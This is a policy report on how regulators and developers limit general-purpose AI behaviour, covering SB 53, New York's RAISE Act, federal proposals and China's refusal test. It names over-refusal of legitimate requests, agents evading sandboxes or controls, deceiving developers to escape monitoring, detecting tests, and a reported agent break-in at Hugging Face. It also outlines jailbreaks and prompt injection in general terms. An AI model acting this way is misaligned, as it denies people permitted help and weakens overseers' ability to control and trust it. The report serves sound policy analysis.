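# Limiting what general-purpose AI systems will do: weapons information, cyberattack assistance and harm from malfunctions

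## How and why policymakers limit what AI systems will do

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task in many settings. The same model may summarise a lease for one person and debug a payroll program for another. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Another is agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites.

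Most product regulation starts from what a product is for. A regulator approves a drug for a condition after asking whether it treats that condition without doing too much harm, and a car has to be safe to drive. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because users decide its purposes after release, one request at a time. A regulator also cannot simply have the harmful abilities removed, since many of them are also useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, notes that "systems that write functional code also help create malware." Such abilities are usually called dual-use because they serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

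One approach is to leave a system's purposes open and limit particular behaviours. A limit is a rule about what a system must not say or do, whether a legislature, a standards body or the developer sets it. A safeguard is a technical or organisational means of enforcing that rule.

### What a limit on behaviour is not

Governments can also ban certain uses of AI, and debates often confuse these bans with limits on a system's behaviour. Use bans apply to people, as when the EU's AI Act restricts how they may use AI-based video surveillance, while behavioural limits apply to the system, whatever its user wants. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of an agent that must not spy on people through webcams even when doing so would help with a legitimate request. Use bans are mostly enforced through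 penalties after a violation, while a regulator can turn a behavioural limit into a design requirement that a developer has to meet before release.

Access restrictions determine who may use a model. Access ranges from use only within the developer's company to letting anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can restrict access without changing what the model does.

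Stopping AI development goes further than limiting what AI systems will do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, treats tracking AI chips as essential to many plans for stopping development, because authorities must know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Limits on behaviour do not require tracking chips, but they leave a capable model in use, so preventing harm depends on the safeguards.

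The World Economic Forum group says a prohibition should be clear enough to measure, cover conduct that almost everyone finds unacceptable, and apply the same way everywhere. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is clearly unacceptable to almost everyone, but it is hard to define. The group points out that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. For example, a trained chemist might be able to use a remark that wouldn't help a beginner.

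### Weapons, cyberattacks and malfunctions

Policymakers have focused mostly on three categories of harm. The first is weapons information, meaning help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is cyberattack assistance, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computer systems or writing malicious software. The third is harm from malfunctions, where a system does damage that nobody asked for. California's frontier AI law defines harms of these kinds, but the wording varies widely elsewhere.

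Bengio and colleagues classify weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and treat malfunctions as a separate category. They also discuss systemic risks, such as job losses, which limits on one model's behaviour could do little about. The type of risk determines which safeguards can work.

Weapons and cyberattack harms involve a person who intends them. That person has to ask the model for help, and the request carries some sign, however faint, of their intent. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, relies on that sign, but two people can send the same words for opposite reasons. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points in national plans for responding to a biological threat, whose answer could educate a student or a defender but could also inform an attacker. Similarly, a security engineer testing an employer's network asks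 much the same questions as an attacker would. Any rule strict enough to stop the attacker will sometimes block the engineer's legitimate request, which is called a wrongful refusal.

With malfunctions, the request gives no such sign. Suppose a firm asks an agent to settle its invoices and the agent pays one supplier forty times. The request was ordinary, and a model that declined it would be useless for bookkeeping. Developers could train the model to stop at the second payment, but it would have to recognise that payment as a mistake, and a model that reliably did so would mostly not have malfunctioned in the first place. Limits on malfunctions therefore depend on controls outside the model's judgement: which systems it can reach, how much it can spend, and who must approve a step before it takes effect. These controls matter more for agents, because people have less chance to step in before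 a failure does harm.

The line between misuse and malfunction is not always clear. An AI agent may break into a computer system that nobody told it to attack, and the damage then looks like a cyberattack although the cause is a malfunction. The choice of safeguard depends on the cause, and refusing malicious requests would not prevent this harm because no malicious user is involved.

### Where a limit can be enforced

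Developers can intervene at many points, from the collection of training data to an agent's last action. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, divides current practices for preventing misuse into measures within the model, measures around the deployed model, and evaluations before release that inform both.

Developers can start limiting what a model will do when they choose its training data. A model trained on virology papers may be better at assisting with dangerous biology, so a developer can remove such papers before training. Filtering datasets as large as modern ones is expensive, some documents are misclassified, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This makes it fairly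 promising for limiting weapons information but less so for cyberattacks, since attackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge about software.

Refusal training comes later and is a form of fine-tuning, further training that changes how an existing model behaves. In the main method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers then construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. They have to think of possible failures themselves, because they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the period when GPT-4 was new, reports that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking responses by 82%. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work, but users still found a jailbreak, a way of asking that makes a model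 give help it was trained to refuse, within 24 hours of release. Newer models resist most of the older jailbreaks, though people keep finding new ones. Refusal training also makes models turn down some harmless requests.

A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge needed to answer it. Unlearning targets that knowledge, using specialised algorithms to suppress an ability the model has already acquired, such as one related to biological threats. When this works, even a cleverly worded request cannot bring out the ability. However, current algorithms are fragile and can damage related abilities that a vaccine researcher might want.

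A filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them, without changing the model itself. Developers typically train it on examples that people have labelled harmful or benign, or use another language model to do the screening. Screening answers as well as requests is worthwhile because an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous reply. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse and accidental harm, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

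Account checks let a provider treat users differently, which none of these measures do. In the arrangement that Clifford describes, a provider flags a user whose requests repeatedly trip a filter, then warns them, reduces their access or bans the account. This takes away some privacy, and it can shut out safety researchers, whose work may look just like misuse. A developer can also loosen limits for users it knows. Under trusted access, it gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from everyone else, so the security engineer can get an answer that an unvetted user cannot.

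For agents, the important safeguards limit actions. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting outside systems. It might prevent the agent from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. This helps a great deal to contain mistakes, but it also rules out some tasks, such as booking flights, because the agent has to connect to the airline. A less restrictive alternative is to have a person approve each consequential step before the agent takes it. However, people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which researchers call automation bias, and a service with millions of simultaneous conversations moves too fast for people to check each one.

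None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers increasingly combine them, for example by filtering the inputs and outputs of a model that already has refusal training. This approach, which engineers call defence in depth, helps most when the measures fail for different reasons.

### Ways round a limit

The known routes fall into six groups.

- A user can disguise a request, so that its harmful purpose no longer shows.
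- A user can split a task into parts that each look harmless.
- Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter the model and remove its refusals, which makes open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, a special case.
- A user whom one model refuses can turn to another model with looser limits.
- A user can add outside software that supplies what the model lacks or carries out what the model only describes.
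- An agent can work around a barrier while pursuing its task, without any user wanting it to.

Disguising a harmful request works against refusal training and request filters because both rely on the text they are given, but it cannot extract knowledge that the model never had. Splitting a task into separate requests gets around any safeguard that checks one exchange at a time, which is a reason to monitor accounts over longer periods. Switching to another developer's model gets around any safeguard that a single developer can build, and this is probably the strongest practical argument for rules that bind all developers.

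Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also compile developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of such attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high. The decline is progress, but a determined attacker can easily make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

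An agent that works around a barrier poses a different problem, because there is no attacker to deter or ban. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session in London in December 2025, where experts warned that a capable model without access to some resource might exploit a flaw in its own hosting environment or persuade a person to obtain the resource for it. A sandbox addresses such a flaw only if its builders find the flaw before the model does.

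### Deciding when a limit is worth its cost

Every safeguard costs money, removes abilities or causes wrongful refusals, so policymakers have to ask how much benefit a limit brings. They usually do this by considering marginal risk, which is how far releasing a model raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a library book gives the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Researchers estimate one part of marginal risk by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they have. Uplift studies compare people working without AI to people who have AI assistance, and sometimes to an AI system working by itself.

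The concept of marginal risk is useful because it requires anyone who proposes a limit to name the alternative that a malicious user would otherwise turn to. Bengio and colleagues describe a flaw in it, which is that small increases add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, each increase looks tolerable, but the risk ends up about 63% above where it began. The choice of baseline is a related difficulty, because once one developer has released a dangerous model, the next can truthfully say that a similar model adds almost no risk.

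Attacks can also be stopped outside the AI system. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes misuse as a chain of three stages, the first of which is gaining access to a harmful capability. Someone who has obtained instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Where such barriers are strong, gaps in the limits on what a model will say do less damage. But Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold back people who want these weapons.

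That uncertainty is part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed to harm. The lag also affects the report, which covers only evidence from before December 2025. Better testing would ease the dilemma, but testing before release has become less trustworthy. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and laboratory results do not reliably predict what happens outside the laboratory.

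The dilemma is more acute for some categories of harm than for others. Security analysts have documented criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, and everyday malfunctions are easy to observe. Evidence on biological weapons comes largely from tests and modelling, and the evidence that would settle the matter is an actual attack. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons, and the developers released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof. Acting before there is proof seems reasonable, at least for measures that are easy to undo. A company can loosen an overcautious filter fairly quickly, but a statute takes longer to amend, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

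### From Bletchley to the call for red lines

International work on these limits is usually dated from November 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union expressed concern about highly capable general-purpose models. They distinguished "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration therefore covers, in outline, all three categories in this report. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to build their own policies, but they set no limits.

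At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise was voluntary, and the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with government input where appropriate. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks during 2025.

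Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued their own text at the same summit, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, which had agreed to the Bletchley text, did not join this one. The ministers described severe risks from models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, including by circumventing safeguards. The statement does not mention cyberattacks, which were prominent at Bletchley. The ministers planned to work out shared thresholds before the next summit, in France.

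In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but its examples include bans on deploying AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and on developing systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them.

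The organisers argue from precedent that this is feasible. States negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and the verification body under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because inspectors can count shells, whereas complying with a behavioural red line means showing that a model will not do something whatever anyone types into it. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, supporters of the campaign ask whether developers of today's language models can prove this, and answer "probably they cannot". They conclude that developers must find designs that permit proof, just as a nuclear operator must demonstrate safety before starting a reactor. A sceptic could conclude from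 the same premise that a strictly enforced red line would, for now, amount to a ban on the models themselves.

Many people sympathetic to red lines have settled for measures short of a treaty. At the London session in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries broadly favoured gradual steps, such as procurement conditions, sector rules and model laws that countries could adapt. They doubted that governments competing over technology would accept binding international constraints.

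Events in 2026 have mostly borne them out. The campaign had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a document listing red lines. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports broad appeals for cooperation but no agreed prohibitions. On September 7 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, in a speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On November 24, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking states to agree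 on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

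## California's frontier AI law and the harms it names

No international agreement yet limits what AI systems will do, but some American states have passed laws about the most serious harms. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its influence extends well beyond the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The law defines certain harms in detail and requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing the risks, follow that plan and report serious incidents. It does not prohibit a model from producing any particular output.

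### How the law defines catastrophic risk

The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm. A frontier model is one whose training took more than a set amount of computing. Mass harm means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

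- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This list only roughly matches the usual categories of weapons, cyberattacks and malfunctions. The cyberattack clause covers attacks that a model carries out largely by itself. It does not seem to apply if a hacker uses a model to write malicious software and then runs the attack personally, however great the damage. Malfunctions count only if the model evades control or commits one of the listed kinds of act without supervision, and everyday failures fall far below the thresholds. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually.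 Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost victims $2 billion without any of them qualifying.

The Legislature excluded from the definition risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The most important exclusion for weapons information covers model outputs that are already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A staff analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists this exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns."

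The exclusion writes a version of marginal risk into law, with information publicly available from sources other than foundation models as the baseline. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same answer. The meaning of "substantially similar form" is less clear. If a model collects facts scattered across forty technical papers, explains them and corrects the user's misunderstandings, the statute does not settle whether the exclusion would apply. Each fact was public, but the user could not have found the combined explanation anywhere.

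### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which the National Law Review describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But the developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so the kind of voluntary promise companies made in Seoul becomes enforceable.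 A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

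Developers have to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
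- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most of these require that someone has already been hurt. California's deadline would probably apply to a break-in without physical injuries, such as the one OpenAI's agents carried out at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, only if the break-in met the deception test.

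The law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The state has few other ways to learn of a violation, because legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 that appeared in earlier versions of the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney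 general.

The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The money alone would not deter a large developer, but the California penalty may still matter if violations accumulate or a finding damages the company's reputation.

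### An example: partial help with a weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a chatbot that counts as a frontier model. A user asks for help making a chemical weapon. The chatbot declines to give a method, but over the next hour its answers to several narrower questions solve part of the problem. The user never builds anything, and a company employee finds the conversation a week later.

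The chatbot's answers do not themselves violate SB 53, because the law does not prohibit any output. They would reveal a catastrophic risk only if the help were "expert-level", which the statute does not define. Partial help could qualify if it covered the step where amateurs usually fail, but a long summary of introductory chemistry probably would not. The exclusion for public information would apply if the same explanations were available in a textbook. There would also have to be a foreseeable and material risk that such help would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident.

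Even if the answers meet all these conditions, the company probably has no incident to report, because nobody was harmed, nobody stole the weights and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. The 15-day deadline would apply if the user had carried out an attack that harmed enough people.

The company's own documents matter more. If the company promised in its framework to filter conversations about chemical weapons, and staff had switched the filter off to save money, it broke its framework and could face a penalty. It could also be liable for a materially false statement about the risk. But if a competitor had promised only to "monitor chemical risks" in its framework, the same conversation on its chatbot might involve no violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, although customers, journalists and legislators could criticize them for it.

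### The computing threshold

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations, or basic calculations, to train it. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 8,000 years to do this, and 25,000 such chips would need about four months. Legislators use the amount of computation as a proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't measure dangerous abilities until there is a model to test.

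The proxy has become less reliable as training methods have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes that some of these models advanced the frontier of capabilities.

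SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. This rule stops a company from staying below the threshold by training a base model with little computing power and then using much more to improve it. However, backslashN reports a social media clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes this later training, so most of the year's Claude models still appear to fall outside the definition.

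The law still covers Anthropic if the company has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that the word "most" allows for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed it. But the duties apply to frontier models, so SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a capable Claude model below the threshold, and Anthropic would not have to report a serious incident involving that model by the law's deadline. Anthropic may choose to publish the same information anyway, but the public would be relying on the company's goodwill.

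It is also unclear how the threshold applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The statute does not explicitly count the computing power that went into the larger model, so the small model could gain abilities that took much more computing power to develop and still stay below the threshold.

In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general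 adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

Replacing the threshold would be difficult. A lower threshold would cover more of today's strong models, but also weaker ones whose developers used computing power inefficiently. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. It captures improvements in method that a count of operations does not, but it leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, where developers teach it to write code and solve science problems. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would most closely measure what legislators care about, but developers would be unsure of their obligations until training was well under way.

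### New York's law and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the act's text with one modelled on California's, dropping the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

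New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final act neither protects whistleblowers nor requires third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The most important difference may be that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so it could add detail without waiting for legislators. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

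Congress could pass a law that overrides (pre-empts) these state laws, but it has not done so. SB 53 therefore remains enforceable for now. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody has formally introduced the bill. The question will pass to the new Congress that begins on January 3, 2027.

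Supporters of pre-emption argue that differing state laws impose costs without making anyone safer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." That concern is reasonable in general, but it is weaker for frontier models because New York copied most of California's text. A company that must report in 72 hours in one state and 15 days in the other can meet both requirements by following the shorter deadline.

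### Federal alternatives

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, it concluded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. SB 53 does not require outside auditors, so the accord goes further than California's law in this respect. But no statute punishes a company for missing the deadline.

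Senators have considered a binding duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the version negotiators discussed in September 2026, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care does not require legislators to list forbidden outputs. In the chemical weapon example, an official could ask whether a reasonable developer would have caught the follow-up questions, even if the company's framework did not mention them. However, developers might not learn what counts as reasonable until a dispute arises.

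*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal with no named author, recommends that federal agencies publish a hazard scale within six months. The agencies would include the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require safeguards defined in advance, much as laboratories handling more dangerous pathogens must meet higher biosafety levels.

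Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards during development. The proposal borrows this arrangement from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Defence contractors would have further duties, including independent testing before deployment, and could be liable for resulting harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs.

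The hazard scale would specify how much protection a given capability requires, which SB 53 leaves each developer to decide. It would depend on tests that can place a model at the right level. Biosafety levels work partly because a known pathogen's properties are fairly stable, whereas fine-tuning or new software tools can change what a model can do after its assessment.

### Disclosure rules and binding standards

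The main argument for disclosure is that regulators do not yet know which safeguards to require. The free-market Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, argues that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and that frameworks and incident reports will give policymakers the information to write better laws. If legislators had required a particular kind of filter in 2025, developers might still be maintaining it after attackers had learned to bypass it. Disclosure also avoids making the state decide which answers a chatbot may give. Such decisions would cause wrongful refusals and could raise free-speech objections.

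Advocates of binding standards reply that a company can disclose an inadequate plan and follow it faithfully. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately. It also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for mandatory standards set by government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

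On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had recently signed bills creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety. The state's experience so far supports disclosure advocates' claim that transparency can be a first step, but it also suggests that officials no longer consider transparency enough.

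Critics of both approaches worry that regulation entrenches large firms. Compliance costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Large companies can also influence the rules. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the leading firms largely create. ARI notes that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation.

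The objection is fairly weak for disclosure, since SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It is stronger against embedded examiners and mandatory audits, which could cost much more. Exempting small companies would reduce that burden, but Kaplan's figures show that a broad exemption is risky, because more small companies will be able to build strong models if those models need less computing power than legislators assumed. Basing the requirements on the hazards found when a model is tested would work better than exempting companies by size, provided the government paid for some of the testing.

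## China's refusal test for AI services

China's standard for generative AI services sets numerical targets for refusals. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and at most 5% of those in another. Few rules anywhere limit a model's answers so directly. California's law, by contrast, leaves each developer to decide what its models should refuse.

The standard has appeared in two versions. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the second, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), as a national standard in 2025. It took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which offer their own AI models, helped draft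 it.

### How the test works

A provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank and counts the refusals. With samples of 300, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. The provider has to update the refusal bank at least once a month.

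Without the second bank, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 5% ceiling makes wrongful refusals count against the provider, which California's SB 53 does not do.

A separate test covers the content of the answers the model does give. The provider samples at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 types of content that the standard lists as risks. People check one sample, and software checks another. If a model responds to a hateful question by explaining why the premise is false, it has not refused, but its answer could still pass this test.

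The refusal targets are the same in both versions but carry less legal weight in the newer one. TC260 wrote them as requirements in 2024, but in the 2025 standard they are in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% target for answers is in the main text. The main text also includes an instruction for providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The whole document is a recommended standard, as the "T" in GB/T indicates.

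### How the test connects to registration

The test gets most of its force from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 calls for a security assessment, and TC260-003 set the standard for it, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A company registering a service with the authorities should carry out the assessment and submit a report. The 2025 standard is also meant to support registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

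Under TC260-003, a company can test its own model or hire an outside assessor. If it tests the model itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report. A company that builds its service on someone else's model has to choose one that is already registered.

A failing score does not automatically keep a service off the market. The provider can report that the service does not conform, explain why and describe how it plans to improve. The overall result is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify how officials should treat this result. Both versions cover services offered to the public, so they do little about open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove.

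### What the questions cover

The refusal bank must cover 17 types of content, with at least 20 questions on each. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or health. The other eight come under the heading of violating "socialist core values":

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image;
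- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability;
- promoting terrorism or extremism;
- promoting ethnic hatred;
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography;
- spreading false and harmful information;
- other content that Chinese law prohibits.

None of the 17 types mentions help with weapons or cyberattacks. The bank must contain at least 60 questions on the first three subjects in this list but need not include any on nerve agents or malicious software. A provider could add some under the headings of terrorism or prohibited content, or among the 160 questions left over once the minimums are met. The wider list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or cyberattacks either. Its other 14 entries concern commercial violations, individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

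In one sentence of its general provisions, TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself. The committee attached no test questions to that sentence, and the 2025 standard omits it.

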